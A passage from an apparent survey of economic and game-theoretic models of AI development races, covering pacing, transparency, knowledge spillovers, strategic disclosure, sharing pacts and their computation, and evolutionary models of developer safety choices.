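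Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of this plan with the value of pacing. Solving their condition for the constant-hazard example gives the longest lag at which pacing can still hold:

| Hazard per year | α = 0.20, β = 0.10 | α = 0.40, β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 5.5% | 1 year | 4 months |
| 6% | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 8% | 8 years | 2 years |
| 10% | any lag | 3.3 years |
| 20% | any lag | any lag |

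A lag of a few months would break pacing only if the hazard were close to the lower cutoff, where pacing is barely better than racing. The lag matters over a wider range of hazards when rivalry is strong, because a lead then takes more from the rival. Above the upper cutoff the lag is harmless, since a firm would hold back even without the threat of a race.

The relevant lag is the time between a firm building a system and letting its rival know about it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could shorten this lag, without releasing anything earlier, by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow its internal research. The firm might do this out of self-interest, because a rival that can see it pacing has less reason to race. The length of the lag in practice and the hazard it has to be compared with are both empirical questions.

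### When seeing the rival makes things worse

Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about openness. They model the same race as Armstrong and colleagues, but with two states and some luck. As before, a state's performance is its capability (between 0 and μ) minus its safety level, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level.

If the states' performance levels are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

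$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52% chance of winning if $m$ is 1 and a 65% chance if $m$ is 6. In the limit as $m$ goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far apart the states are. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because both know the laggard is unlikely to win. States that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In a fully decisive race, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the race perfectly safe, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

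If each state knows only its own capability, weak states take risks even when their rival is far ahead or just as weak. Public information prevents some of this risk-taking, so whether it is safer than private information depends on how decisive the race is. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous when $m$ is higher.

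The effect of making information public also depends on the range of possible capabilities. In a fully decisive race, their formulas put the chance of disaster in the main example at about 49% whether information is public or private. With a wider range (μ = 3), the chance is about 27% with public information and 13% with private information. A wider range makes it less likely that two states are close in capability, but it reduces the chance that both are weak by much more, and with private information a fully decisive race is dangerous only when both are weak.

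In every case, the states are at least as safe when none knows any state's capability, even its own, as when each knows only its own. Keeping states ignorant of their own capability isn't very practical as a policy, since a state will usually have some idea of what it can build.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. The cases make the mechanisms easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for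 the model because it is hard to tell how close two rivals thought they were without looking at how they behaved.

### Two kinds of information

The models disagree about transparency mainly because they differ in what a state or firm can do with what it learns. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state acts only once, so information about the rival only changes how tempting it is to cut corners. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can slow down in response to its rival slowing down, but only if it can see that the rival has done so.

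The two models also concern different information. Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when a state learns how capable its rival is. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms know how long they have been developing, but neither knows whether the other has stopped. Better information can still do harm there if it leads firms to wait for proof instead of stopping on an agreed date.

This suggests that rivals should be more willing to reveal their conduct than their position. An inspector might confirm that a laboratory has kept to an agreed speed without disclosing how advanced its best system is. That would support pacing while revealing less about how close the race is. But none of these models tests such an arrangement. It might not work for long, because a rival that knew a laboratory's starting point and speed could estimate its current position.

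### What the firms cannot affect

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, knowledge never passes from one firm to the other, so a follower can catch up only through its own work. A leader that pauses gives the follower time to do that work but doesn't share its discoveries. The technology-sharing pact is the opposite extreme. If followers could copy, a secret lead would fade after the rival discovered it, and firms would gain less from cheating.

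In the September model, safety research also advances at speed $g$ whether the firms race, pace or pause, and they can't spend money to speed it up. Assuming the same speed in all three cases favours pausing, because a pause could slow safety research if researchers learn partly by working with new systems. Suppose two firms are level and two years ahead of safety research, measured by the time it needs to catch up. With a hazard of 8%, they would wait, since two years is less than the limit of 2.3. If pausing halved the speed of safety research, the wait would be four years and they would race instead.

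## When discoveries benefit every competitor

Knowledge often spreads between rivals without any agreement to share it. Researchers publish papers, staff move to rival firms, and engineers take apart a competitor's product to see how it works. The player that made the discovery may be unable to prevent this. Such spillovers change what each player knows and how hard each tries to learn more.

### Two rules for spreading knowledge

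In the simplest rule, a player's stock grows by its own discoveries plus a fraction $s$ of its rivals' discoveries:

$$\text{new stock} = \text{old stock} + \text{own discoveries} + s\times\text{rivals' discoveries}.$$

Every discovery stays secret when $s=0$ and reaches all competitors when $s=1$. *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (Spence, 1984) used a similar rule for firms whose research lowers their production costs.

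Suppose the leader starts with twelve discoveries and the laggard with nine. In each period the leader makes two new discoveries and the laggard makes one. Their stocks then develop as follows:

| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 and 9 (gap 3) | 12 and 9 (gap 3) | 12 and 9 (gap 3) |
| Period 1 | 14 and 10 (gap 4) | 14.5 and 11 (gap 3.5) | 15 and 12 (gap 3) |
| Period 2 | 16 and 11 (gap 5) | 17 and 13 (gap 4) | 18 and 15 (gap 3) |
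| Period 3 | 18 and 12 (gap 6) | 19.5 and 15 (gap 4.5) | 21 and 18 (gap 3) |

Even complete spillovers don't close the gap here, because only new discoveries spill over and the leader keeps its three old ones to itself. The leader also ends up with 21 discoveries, instead of the 18 it would have had alone. Both results assume that the two players never discover the same thing. If the laggard were only repeating the leader's earlier work, as in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader would learn nothing from it, and at $s=1$ the laggard would catch up after three periods.

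Economists who study how poorer countries catch up often use a different rule, in which the laggard copies a fraction of the gap. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel describe a version in which a country advances partly by innovating and partly by imitating whoever is at the frontier. If the laggard in the example copies half of the gap each period and the leader copies nothing, the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.5, then to 2.25 and about 2.1, and settles at 2. At that distance, the laggard copies one discovery per period and makes one itself, which matches the leader's two. A faster leader therefore stays ahead, but its lead is limited.

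### Less research, but more from it

Spillovers avoid duplicated work. For two firms to gain ten units of knowledge each, they must make 20 discoveries between them at $s=0$ but only ten at $s=1$. Spillovers also spread the benefits of a discovery to more people and make it less valuable to be first, but they weaken each firm's incentive to do research.

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how these effects combine when two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. A firm's research lowers its own unit cost by $x$ and its rival's by $sx$. For illustration, let the unit cost start at 100, let the market price be 200 minus the total quantity sold, and let research cost $x^2$. Their formulas then give:

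| Spillover (s) | Research per firm, chosen separately | Resulting fall in each firm's unit cost | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Resulting fall in each firm's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

When the firms choose their research separately, each does half as much under complete spillovers as under complete secrecy, but its costs fall by the same amount. With partial spillovers, each firm does less research than under complete secrecy, yet its costs fall further.

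Whether less research makes a dangerous technology safer depends on where the danger comes from. In Stafford and Trager's model, each period of research carries a risk of failure, so halving the research would halve the expected failures. If the danger comes instead from what players know and can deploy, halving the research would not reduce it, because shared discoveries leave both firms knowing as much as before.

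The last two columns show what happens if the firms agree on how much research to do but still compete for customers. When spillovers are below 0.5, one firm's research takes sales from the other, so firms that consider their joint profit do less research. When spillovers are above 0.5, one firm's research helps the other sell more, so they do more. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, credit Spence with highlighting research joint ventures as a remedy when firms do too little research because others benefit from it. For a dangerous technology, this remedy could backfire, because an alliance between two AI companies might speed up research unless the partners also considered the harm it could do to both.

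In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expected spillovers to be larger for general, early-stage research than for applied development, and larger between partners in a research agreement than from those partners to outsiders. So $s$ can differ between two discoveries made by the same firm.

Spillovers can also improve a laggard's chance of winning. In Stafford and Trager's example, leaks that cut the gap from three discoveries to one would roughly double the laggard's chance of reaching TAI first. A laggard that would otherwise have dropped out may keep racing. Dangerous knowledge may also reach people who aren't in the race but could misuse it. The models of cost-cutting firms leave out such people, so they can't show whether the benefits of spreading knowledge outweigh that danger.

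### The research needed to learn from others

The rules so far let a player learn from others without doing any research itself. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to understand what others have found, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. If a firm needs this ability to benefit from spillovers, spillovers give it a reason to do more research.

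If a rival does two units of research and half of it always spills over, a firm's knowledge grows by one unit when it does no research, by two when it does one unit and by three when it does two. Each unit of its own research adds one unit of knowledge. If instead a firm doing $x$ units of research can use only a share $x/(1+x)$ of its rival's, it learns nothing when it does no research. With one unit, it can use half of its rival's research and gains two units in total. With two units, it can use two thirds and gains about 3.3. The first unit of its own research now adds two units of knowledge instead of one.

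Cohen and Levinthal concluded that spillovers may increase an industry's research, and their regressions supported the idea that the ease of learning affects how much firms spend on research. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, objected that a firm that gets better at learning also discourages its rival from doing research, which leaves the firm with less to learn from. In his model, the need to learn raises research only if the market is small or the firm's own research has a weak effect on its ability to learn. Otherwise, both firms do less research. The share $x/(1+x)$ above is a simple case of his learning rule.

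Leahy and Neary use a more general model and find that the need for absorptive capacity makes a firm's own research more effective but reduces the effective spillover between firms. Published knowledge may therefore be much less useful to a competitor than its volume suggests. Aghion and Jaravel add that laggards with little absorptive capacity can fall further behind as the frontier advances. Open publication therefore probably helps rivals near the frontier more than those far behind it.

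This is also a difficulty for the technology-sharing pact. If the laggard needs active researchers to make use of the leader's discoveries, each discovery is less useful to it the longer it has gone without doing research. An agreement might have to let the laggard do some harmless research so that it can benefit from the discoveries it receives.

### When a firm hides a discovery

Firms also decide how much to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm pays a running cost during the first stage and can quit at any time. Each firm grows more pessimistic as time passes without a success.

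A firm that solves stage one can disclose the solution, which earns it a reward but lets its rival start on stage two as well. Or it can keep the solution secret and work on stage two alone. If the rival then solves stage one too, the firm loses its advantage and can expect only half of the combined rewards.

Song and Zhao prove that the game has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which firms disclose early successes, conceal later ones, and quit if they have found nothing by a certain date. Firms conceal successes shortly before that date because a rival that has found nothing is about to quit, and disclosure would keep it in the race.

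In their numerical example, disclosing the first stage is worth 1 and completing the second is worth 0.2. A firm that discloses therefore expects 1 plus half of 0.2, or 1.1. A firm that conceals its solution gets 1.2 if the rival never finds it, but expects only 0.6 if the rival finds it in time. Concealment is better when the rival's chance of finding the solution in time is below one in six.

How much actually spills over depends heavily on the cost of research. The following chances, which follow from Song and Zhao's cutoffs, apply when the first stage is in fact solvable:

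| Running cost of research | First success comes early and the firm discloses it | First success comes late and the firm conceals it | Both quit without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 26% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 2% | 5% |

The period of concealment is equally long in both rows, but it starts much earlier when research is expensive, because firms give up sooner. Song and Zhao also find that two firms competing at the higher cost abandon the project after less total research than a single firm would do, because each firm worries that the other has already succeeded in secret.

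The second-stage prize in this example is small. If it were more than twice the first prize, with the other values unchanged, the condition for disclosure would fail and firms would conceal any solution they found. An AI race in which the last step is worth far more than the earlier ones is closer to this second case. Companies in such a race might voluntarily publish very little, least of all the discoveries that bring them close to the end.

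Song and Zhao contrast the timing of disclosure in their model with that in work by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, where a solution becomes more valuable the longer its owner develops it, so researchers conceal it at first and disclose it when it is mature. In both cases the spillover is smallest when secrecy is most beneficial, so a model with a constant spillover $s$ probably overstates how much rivals learn at the most competitive moments.

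### What another month is worth

Spillovers weaken the reward for research. This may be an advantage if research endangers everyone, though economists usually regard it as a problem. Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard can be used to calculate how large that advantage could be.

In the model, $N$ companies each develop their own AI systems towards the same milestone. A company that does less research arrives later. The delay gives safety research more time, which makes each later step less dangerous, but it also prolongs everyone's exposure to the systems that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month", $V$. If $V$ is 2%, a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.02. $V$ can be negative, for instance if nobody learns anything about safety during the delay.

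Three more quantities describe what a company gives up by waiting:

- $r$ is the discount rate per month, 0.25% in Gan's calibration.
- π is the share of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner as a prize, here 50%. The companies keep the rest in equal parts whether they win or not.
- κ measures how much an early arrival helps in winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a month improves the odds by about 8% and a year makes them 2.5 times as good.

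Suppose three companies are level and one considers arriving a month later. Its own research causes a third of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the hazard by only $V/3$. Receiving its payoff a month later reduces the company's expected value by 0.25%. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Half of its expected value depends on the prize, so this reduces that value by another 2.5%. The company will therefore accept the delay only if $V/3$ is at least 2.75%, so $V$ must be at least 8.25%.

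For any number of companies, the chance of winning falls by about $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$, which lowers a company's expected payoff by a fraction $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. The company accepts the delay if

$$\frac{V}{N}\ge r+\frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N},$$

and multiplying both sides by $N$ gives the racing hurdle:

$$V\ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

A common rule that slows all three companies is worth accepting at a much lower $V$. The companies benefit from the whole of $V$, and one of them still wins the prize, so their only loss from a month's delay is the discounting. They should accept the rule whenever $V$ is at least $r$, or 0.25%.

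The racing hurdle is 8.3% a month, about 33 times the common hurdle of 0.25%. About 0.5 percentage points of the difference arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard it could remove, and the other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. In the calibration, companies slow down until the value of another month falls to the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. The racing hurdle rises with the number of companies, from 5.0% with two to 10.6% with four.

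The formula is more reliable than the 8.3% figure. Gan chose κ so that the companies in the model would put half their computing power into research, and a different assumption about how fast they race would have produced a different hurdle.

### If every company published at once

Now suppose that all the companies publish every finding about AI capabilities immediately. They then share a single frontier, and each company's research advances it for everyone. No company can get ahead by speeding up or fall behind by slowing down, so the contest term disappears from the hurdle.

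A shared frontier also removes the other cause of racing. With separate frontiers, a company can bring its own payoff forward by a month while adding only its own third of the hazard. On a shared frontier, it can do so only by moving every company forward by a month, which adds the whole hazard. Each company therefore accepts a delay whenever $V$ is at least $r$, exactly as under a common rule. Gan proves this without assuming any agreement about speed.

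Real spillovers are usually partial. Gan doesn't work out that case, but combining the same payoffs with the fraction $s$ from the beginning of this section gives a hurdle of

$$\frac{Nr+(1-s)\,\kappa(N-1)\pi}{1+s(N-1)}.$$

For Gan's three companies, this means:

| Share of each finding that reaches rivals (s) | Racing hurdle, per month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.1% |
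| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.25% |

If half of every finding spreads to competitors, the hurdle falls by almost three quarters but is still nine times as high as under a common rule. So partial openness could slow a race considerably if companies respond to incentives as they do in the model.

That proviso matters because publication also makes research more productive. Under the simple spillover rule, three companies that publish everything advance three times as fast as before if they do the same amount of research and never duplicate one another's work. Each would have to cut its research by two thirds to keep the frontier moving at its old speed. Gan measures the shared effort by the companies' average research, not the total, so pooling their findings doesn't speed up progress in this way. This doesn't change the pace that fully rational companies would settle on. But if they responded slowly,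 or cared about being first for reasons other than profit, publication could speed up the race instead.

Gan's companies also pay nothing for research, which affects them only through timing and danger. If each company paid for its own research and shared all the results, it would want to do even less research than the joint optimum, for the same reason as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's firms. Whether that would be good depends on how much society loses by waiting, but Gan's joint optimum is based only on the companies' payoffs.

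Gan names three ways actual publication falls short of the ideal. The most common is probably delay. If companies publish six months late, one company can build up a lead of up to six months. With Gan's value of κ, a six-month lead over two rivals who are tied raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a lag in revealing new systems gives a company a reason to cheat on a slowdown.

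Private research is more damaging. Suppose that two companies publish everything, while the third reads their work and keeps its own findings secret. The third company's research moves only its own frontier, so by the same derivation it faces the full hurdle of 8.3% if it starts level with the others. It has a strong incentive to race, while also benefiting from its rivals' discoveries. Getting every company to publish immediately would therefore require some way to detect concealed findings. Gan doesn't claim that companies would publish without enforcement, and Song and Zhao's result suggests that they would conceal the findings that matter most.

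Foreign rivals may read what domestic companies publish without publishing anything themselves, which puts them in the position of the secretive third company. Gan leaves them out of the model and notes that publication among domestic companies alone would also require limits on foreign access. Such limits are hard to combine with ordinary publication, since a paper that everyone at three large companies can read is unlikely to stay within one country. The hazard in the model also comes only from the companies' own frontiers, so it doesn't rise when a published method helps a criminal or a terrorist. The model therefore provides no support for openness about findings of that kind.

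### Capability knowledge and safety knowledge

Companies have different incentives when a discovery makes AI safer rather than more capable. Suppose three companies each contribute 1% to a monthly hazard of 3%, and one of them finds a method that halves the hazard from any system that uses it. If it keeps the method to itself, the total falls to 2.5%. If it publishes the method and the others adopt it, the total falls to 1.5%. Publishing therefore reduces the hazard three times as much, and the company loses no ground in the race unless the method also helps its rivals build better products or release them sooner.

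A company has good reason to publish safety findings it already has, but less reason to pay for new ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because safety research has large spillovers and high upfront costs. It suggests that compulsory insurance could help if the insurers, or the AI companies through a mutual insurer they own, had to fund such research together. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's example, joint decisions nearly triple research when spillovers are complete. That increase would be welcome in safety research but alarming in capability research, so the scope of a joint venture between AI companies may matter more than whether they form one.

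More safety knowledge can still lead companies to take more risks. In Gan's calibration, companies race faster when safety research is more productive, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remains, unlike in the cases in *Safety Not Guaranteed* where the net effect is harmful. Spreading safety knowledge probably lowers total risk, as long as the companies that receive it use it.

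*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a company determined to race has little use for much safety research, because that research evaluates risks so that developers can tell when their systems are about to exceed what they can handle safely, and hold back. Racing also gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability. If fast-spreading capability knowledge speeds up frontier development, it can therefore reduce the supply of safety knowledge.

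Spreading capability knowledge is much less certain to lower total risk. It does in Gan's model, where the danger comes from a few companies at the frontier and all of them slow down once they can no longer get ahead. It is likely to raise the risk if one important rival keeps its findings secret, or if the danger grows with the number of people who have the technology. A finding may also count as both safety and capability knowledge, since a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer to use and easier to sell.

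## Computing the models across many assumptions

Most of the conclusions about sharing, deploying and racing hold for some parameter values and fail for others. A formula would show exactly where each one stops holding, but models of races with lasting knowledge stocks seldom have one. In Doraszelski's model, for example, each firm's effort depends on both knowledge stocks, and the equation for it generally can't be solved exactly. He approximated the value of the race with a high-order polynomial and then measured how far the polynomial was from satisfying the equation. The error was at most about a ten-millionth of the patent's value.

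Exact solutions are rare because discoveries depend on chance and the players can be in many positions. Rivals who may or may not make a discovery in each period can reach the same gap in an enormous number of ways. Two players with up to 50 discoveries each can be in 2,601 positions, and what a player should do in one of them depends on what both will do in the others.

The same game can also have many equilibria. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, studied two firms that compete on price and can invest in ever cheaper production technology. They found hundreds of millions of Markov-perfect equilibria, even with a fairly coarse list of possible costs. In the vast majority, the firms follow different strategies although they face the same rules.

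### From one case to a map

Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing pact shows how the method works. The first step is to fix the parameters, here at the example values used above. The second is to compute what a race is worth to each player at every gap, because a race follows if a player breaks the pact.

Part of that value is the laggard's chance $w(g)$ of reaching TAI first from a gap of $g$. With a 40% chance of a discovery for each player and a 10% chance that a frontier discovery is TAI,

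$$w(g)=0.216\,w(g+1)+0.504\,w(g)+0.24\,w(g-1).$$

The three numbers are the chances that the gap grows, stays the same or shrinks during one period. They add up to 0.96, and in the remaining 4% of cases the leader finds TAI and wins. $w$ is one half when the gap is zero.

Each chance depends on its neighbours, so there is no obvious one to compute first. A computer can start with $w$ at zero for every gap above zero, put these values into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. For a gap of one, this gives 0.12, then 0.18, then 0.22, eventually settling at 0.35. Payoffs, costs and discounting go into the calculation in the same way.

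The third step is to check whether either player gains by departing from the pact. Testing a departure in a single period is enough, because a player who can't gain from any single departure can't gain from a longer series of them. The computer then records which gaps pass the test. In this example, only a gap of two does.

The last step is to repeat the computation with different parameter values, which is called a parameter sweep. The map below comes from a sweep of the model over five values of α, the benefit of an ordinary discovery, and three of κ, the penalty for losing the race to TAI. Each entry gives the gaps at which the pact works.

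| α | κ = 1 | κ = 4 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 or more | 2 or more | 3 or more |
| 0.6 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| 0.9 | none | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 1.2 | none | none | 3 |
| 1.5 | none | none | none |

In the top row the range has no upper limit, as the first proposition requires when α is below 0.5. That agreement is a useful check on the computation. The Goldilocks effect appears in the rows below, and it narrows and then disappears as ordinary discoveries become more valuable.

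A sweep of this kind only tests a pact that the researcher has already specified. Finding unknown strategies is harder. The usual method alternately updates guesses about strategies and values, and it is not guaranteed to converge. Iskhakov and colleagues cite one study of competing platforms in which the guesses often oscillated.

Equilibria are much easier to find if a game can only move forwards. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, players never lose knowledge, so a computer can start at level 3, where the outcome is certain, and work back to the tie at level 2 and then to the gap, where one player is ahead. Iskhakov and colleagues prove that this method finds an equilibrium in a finite number of steps, provided that each stage can be solved. Stafford and colleagues also restrict the players to a few options. A strategy specifies one of three actions when a player is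 ahead, one of two when it is behind and one of three when it is tied at level 2. There are therefore only 18 possible strategies, and a computer can test them all at every parameter setting.

### Simulating random races

Simulations can also estimate how often races end in disaster, by drawing each discovery and accident at random. But a simulation must start with rules for how the players behave, and checking whether those rules are an equilibrium requires testing alternatives to them.

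Simulation is also less precise than exact calculation, where exact calculation is possible. In the low-enmity example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the chance of disaster is 9% if a full deployment carries an 18% risk. Simulating 1,000 such races would usually give an answer between 7% and 11%, and cutting that error to a tenth would take 100,000 races. In a sweep, random error could look like a boundary between two kinds of behaviour.

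Simulation is more useful for models that are too large to solve exactly, and for showing how a race unfolds. Doraszelski first solves for each firm's effort at every pair of knowledge stocks, then traces the stocks forward from a chosen starting point. Only the discovery is random in his model, so a single path from each starting point is enough. From that path he calculates how likely the race is to have ended by any date, and which firm is likely to have won.

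### Proofs and computations

Stafford and Trager wanted to demonstrate an approach that is partly analytical and partly computational and that others could apply to different assumptions. Their results, and those of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, therefore differ in how firmly they are established:

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| If ordinary discoveries are worth little enough, a large gap can keep the laggard out | proof |
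| Sometimes only a middle range of gaps can prevent a race | proof and computation |
| Some pacts survive hidden research or hidden discoveries | computation |
| Cash can work where sharing fails, and the reverse | computation |
| Safer technology can make a tied race more dangerous | proof, for some parameter ranges |
| Safer technology can make a race with a leader more dangerous | computation |
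| A tie is safer than a gap if the laggard is hostile and capable | proof for some ranges, computation beyond them |

Unlike a proof, which covers every value within its conditions, a computation covers only the values that somebody tried. It is reasonable to guess that the values in between behave similarly, except near a boundary.

The last row has the most support. Besides the main proposition, Stafford and colleagues prove two related results for other parameter ranges. In one, even partial deployment is so risky that tied players wait for level 3, so a tie carries no danger. In the other, partial and full deployment are both so safe that all players always deploy fully. A tie can still be safer than a gap in this case, because when a laggard catches up, somebody is more likely to win, or to reach the harmless level 3, before a disaster.

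The computations suggest that the pattern holds even more broadly, as long as full deployment isn't too much riskier than partial deployment and the more capable version of the technology works often enough.

Both papers leave the details of their numerical work to online appendices, including the methods and the full statement of the Goldilocks result. Neither the appendices nor any code seems to be public. The main texts describe the baseline models fully enough for others to solve them again, but don't list every value the researchers tried.

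### Cheating that nobody sees

In the baseline model, each player sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager use computation to drop that assumption for one player at a time.

First they let the laggard research in secret while it still receives the leader's discoveries. The laggard can't profit from a secret discovery until it starts researching openly, because using the discovery widely would reveal the secret research. If one of its tests causes a failure, the leader learns that the laggard has been cheating, and the pact ends. If the secret research goes badly, the laggard is no further behind than when the pact began.

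With the example values, that option destroys the only pact that works, the one at a gap of two. Suppose the laggard researches secretly for one period, with a 10% chance of a failure. The research and the expected harm from failures reduce its payoff by 1.25. It has a 24% chance of making a discovery while the leader makes none, which leaves it only one behind. It can then leave the pact and race, which is worth about 13 more to it than staying honest. If it finds nothing, it can go back to the pact unless a failure has exposed it. Under the model's rules, the attempt gains the laggard about 1.3 on average, so a leader that expects it won't share.

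Stafford and Trager find that other pacts survive because the laggard has no reason to cheat. This happens if TAI is probably many periods away, or if failures are very likely or very harmful. In those cases, the chance of winning doesn't justify the cost and danger of the research. They add that even a laggard that couldn't be caught would sometimes keep to the pact, since it gets the leader's old discoveries either way and saves the cost of its own research.

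In the second extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so it can no longer demand one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader hands over one discovery every $K$ periods. If a delivery doesn't arrive, the pact ends.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an unlucky leader may go so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating. With the example's discovery rates and an initial gap of two, an honest leader that shares every two periods has a 45% chance of running out before it finds TAI. The chance is 8% if it shares every three periods and about 1% if it shares every four. But sharing less often also gives the laggard less reason to accept the pact.

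According to Stafford and Trager's computations, such a pact can hold if the chance and the benefit of an ordinary discovery are both in a middle range and the chance that any given discovery is TAI is low enough. So in both extensions, agreements can hold when TAI is far away but are much less likely to when it may be close, which is also when cheating would do the most damage.

These are severe tests, since one player in each has no way to monitor the other. In practice the leader would probably notice a large secret programme from its hiring and purchases. Stafford and Trager suggest, without modelling it, that being able to cheat slightly might even help, because a laggard would be more willing to sign and the leader might not mind much.

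### Other versions of the deployment race

Stafford and colleagues test their results by changing the deployment model in three ways.

In one version, Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Their example is aviation accidents in the United States during the Second World War, which killed more than 15,000 people as the military hurried to adopt new aircraft. A player in this version has no reason to deploy early just to prevent a disaster by its rival, but it still wants to win and has to trade safety against performance. Both main results hold, so competition for the prize is enough to produce them without shared harm.

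The original model makes technology at level 3 perfectly safe, which probably makes waiting too attractive. In another version, full deployment is as risky at level 3 as at lower levels, although it is more likely to succeed. The results are largely similar. Once at least one player has reached level 3, the risk of disaster again rises and then falls as full deployment becomes more dangerous. A large gap is riskier than a small gap or a tie if enmity is high and the less advanced technology works well, but it is the safest position if enmity is low or the less advanced technology works poorly.

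With three players, the number of leaders matters as well as the gap. One leader and two laggards are safest when enmity is low or the basic technology seldom works. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the technology works well. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either arrangement. Whether helping one country catch up makes a race safer may therefore depend on where a third country stands.

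These checks make it less likely that the results come from one odd assumption. But they rest largely on numerical examples, and the main text describes each change separately. It doesn't report the effect of combining them, for instance when three players race without a safe level to wait for.

### Populations that copy success

In all the models so far, players work out what their rivals will do. Evolutionary models replace that reasoning with imitation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and race to complete a fixed number of development rounds. A developer may always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy what its opponent did in the previous round.

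Safety costs money and time. An unsafe developer works $s$ times as fast, but it has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out everything it earned. After racing, developers compare results, and one copies another with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $d$ is how much better the other did and β measures how strongly developers respond to success. With β = 0.1, a developer copies somebody who earned 10 more with a probability of 73%.

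Han and colleagues assume that new strategies appear so rarely that at most two are present at any time. This lets them calculate, without simulating individual developers, how likely a new strategy is to spread from one developer to the whole population, and how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

A simple table explains the main result for short races in which the final prize is much larger than the income along the way. It assumes a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and an unsafe developer that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The entries are average payoffs per round, ignoring the small income and safety costs during the race. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

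| Setback risk | Each, if both are safe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each, if both are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

When the risk is 20%, developers earn more if all of them are unsafe, and they become unsafe. At 90%, safety is better for them and more common. At 60%, they would all be better off safe, but copying leads them to become unsafe. Han and colleagues call this middle region the dilemma zone. It runs from $1-1/s$ to $1-1/(3s)$, which is 33% to 78% in the example. They argue that in short races only this zone needs regulation. With five developers in each race instead of two, the zone's upper end rises to 94%, because one unsafe competitor is enough to beat all the safe ones.

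When the prize is far away, developers can earn less because they are too cautious. With an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and no monitoring, developers as a group earn more by being safe only if the setback risk is above 50%, but conditional safety does better than recklessness once the risk is above 25%. Between those two levels, Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking. Their measure of welfare is the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race, so the recommendation is a weak guide for technologies whose accidents hurt the public.

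Stafford and Trager object that this framework leaves out strategic choice and assumes something like natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. In their own model, deploying new technology always carries some risk, and failures hurt the other player too.

The first objection is a strong one. If the setback risk in the example is 70%, an unsafe developer gets 45 against a safe one, less than the 50 it would get by being safe. Two developers who expected each other to be safe would therefore have no reason to change. In the population, unsafe development still spreads, because a safe developer gets almost nothing against an unsafe one. Imitation might describe hundreds of small companies over many product cycles, but it seems less suited to two or three large rivals who watch one another closely and may race for the largest prize only once.

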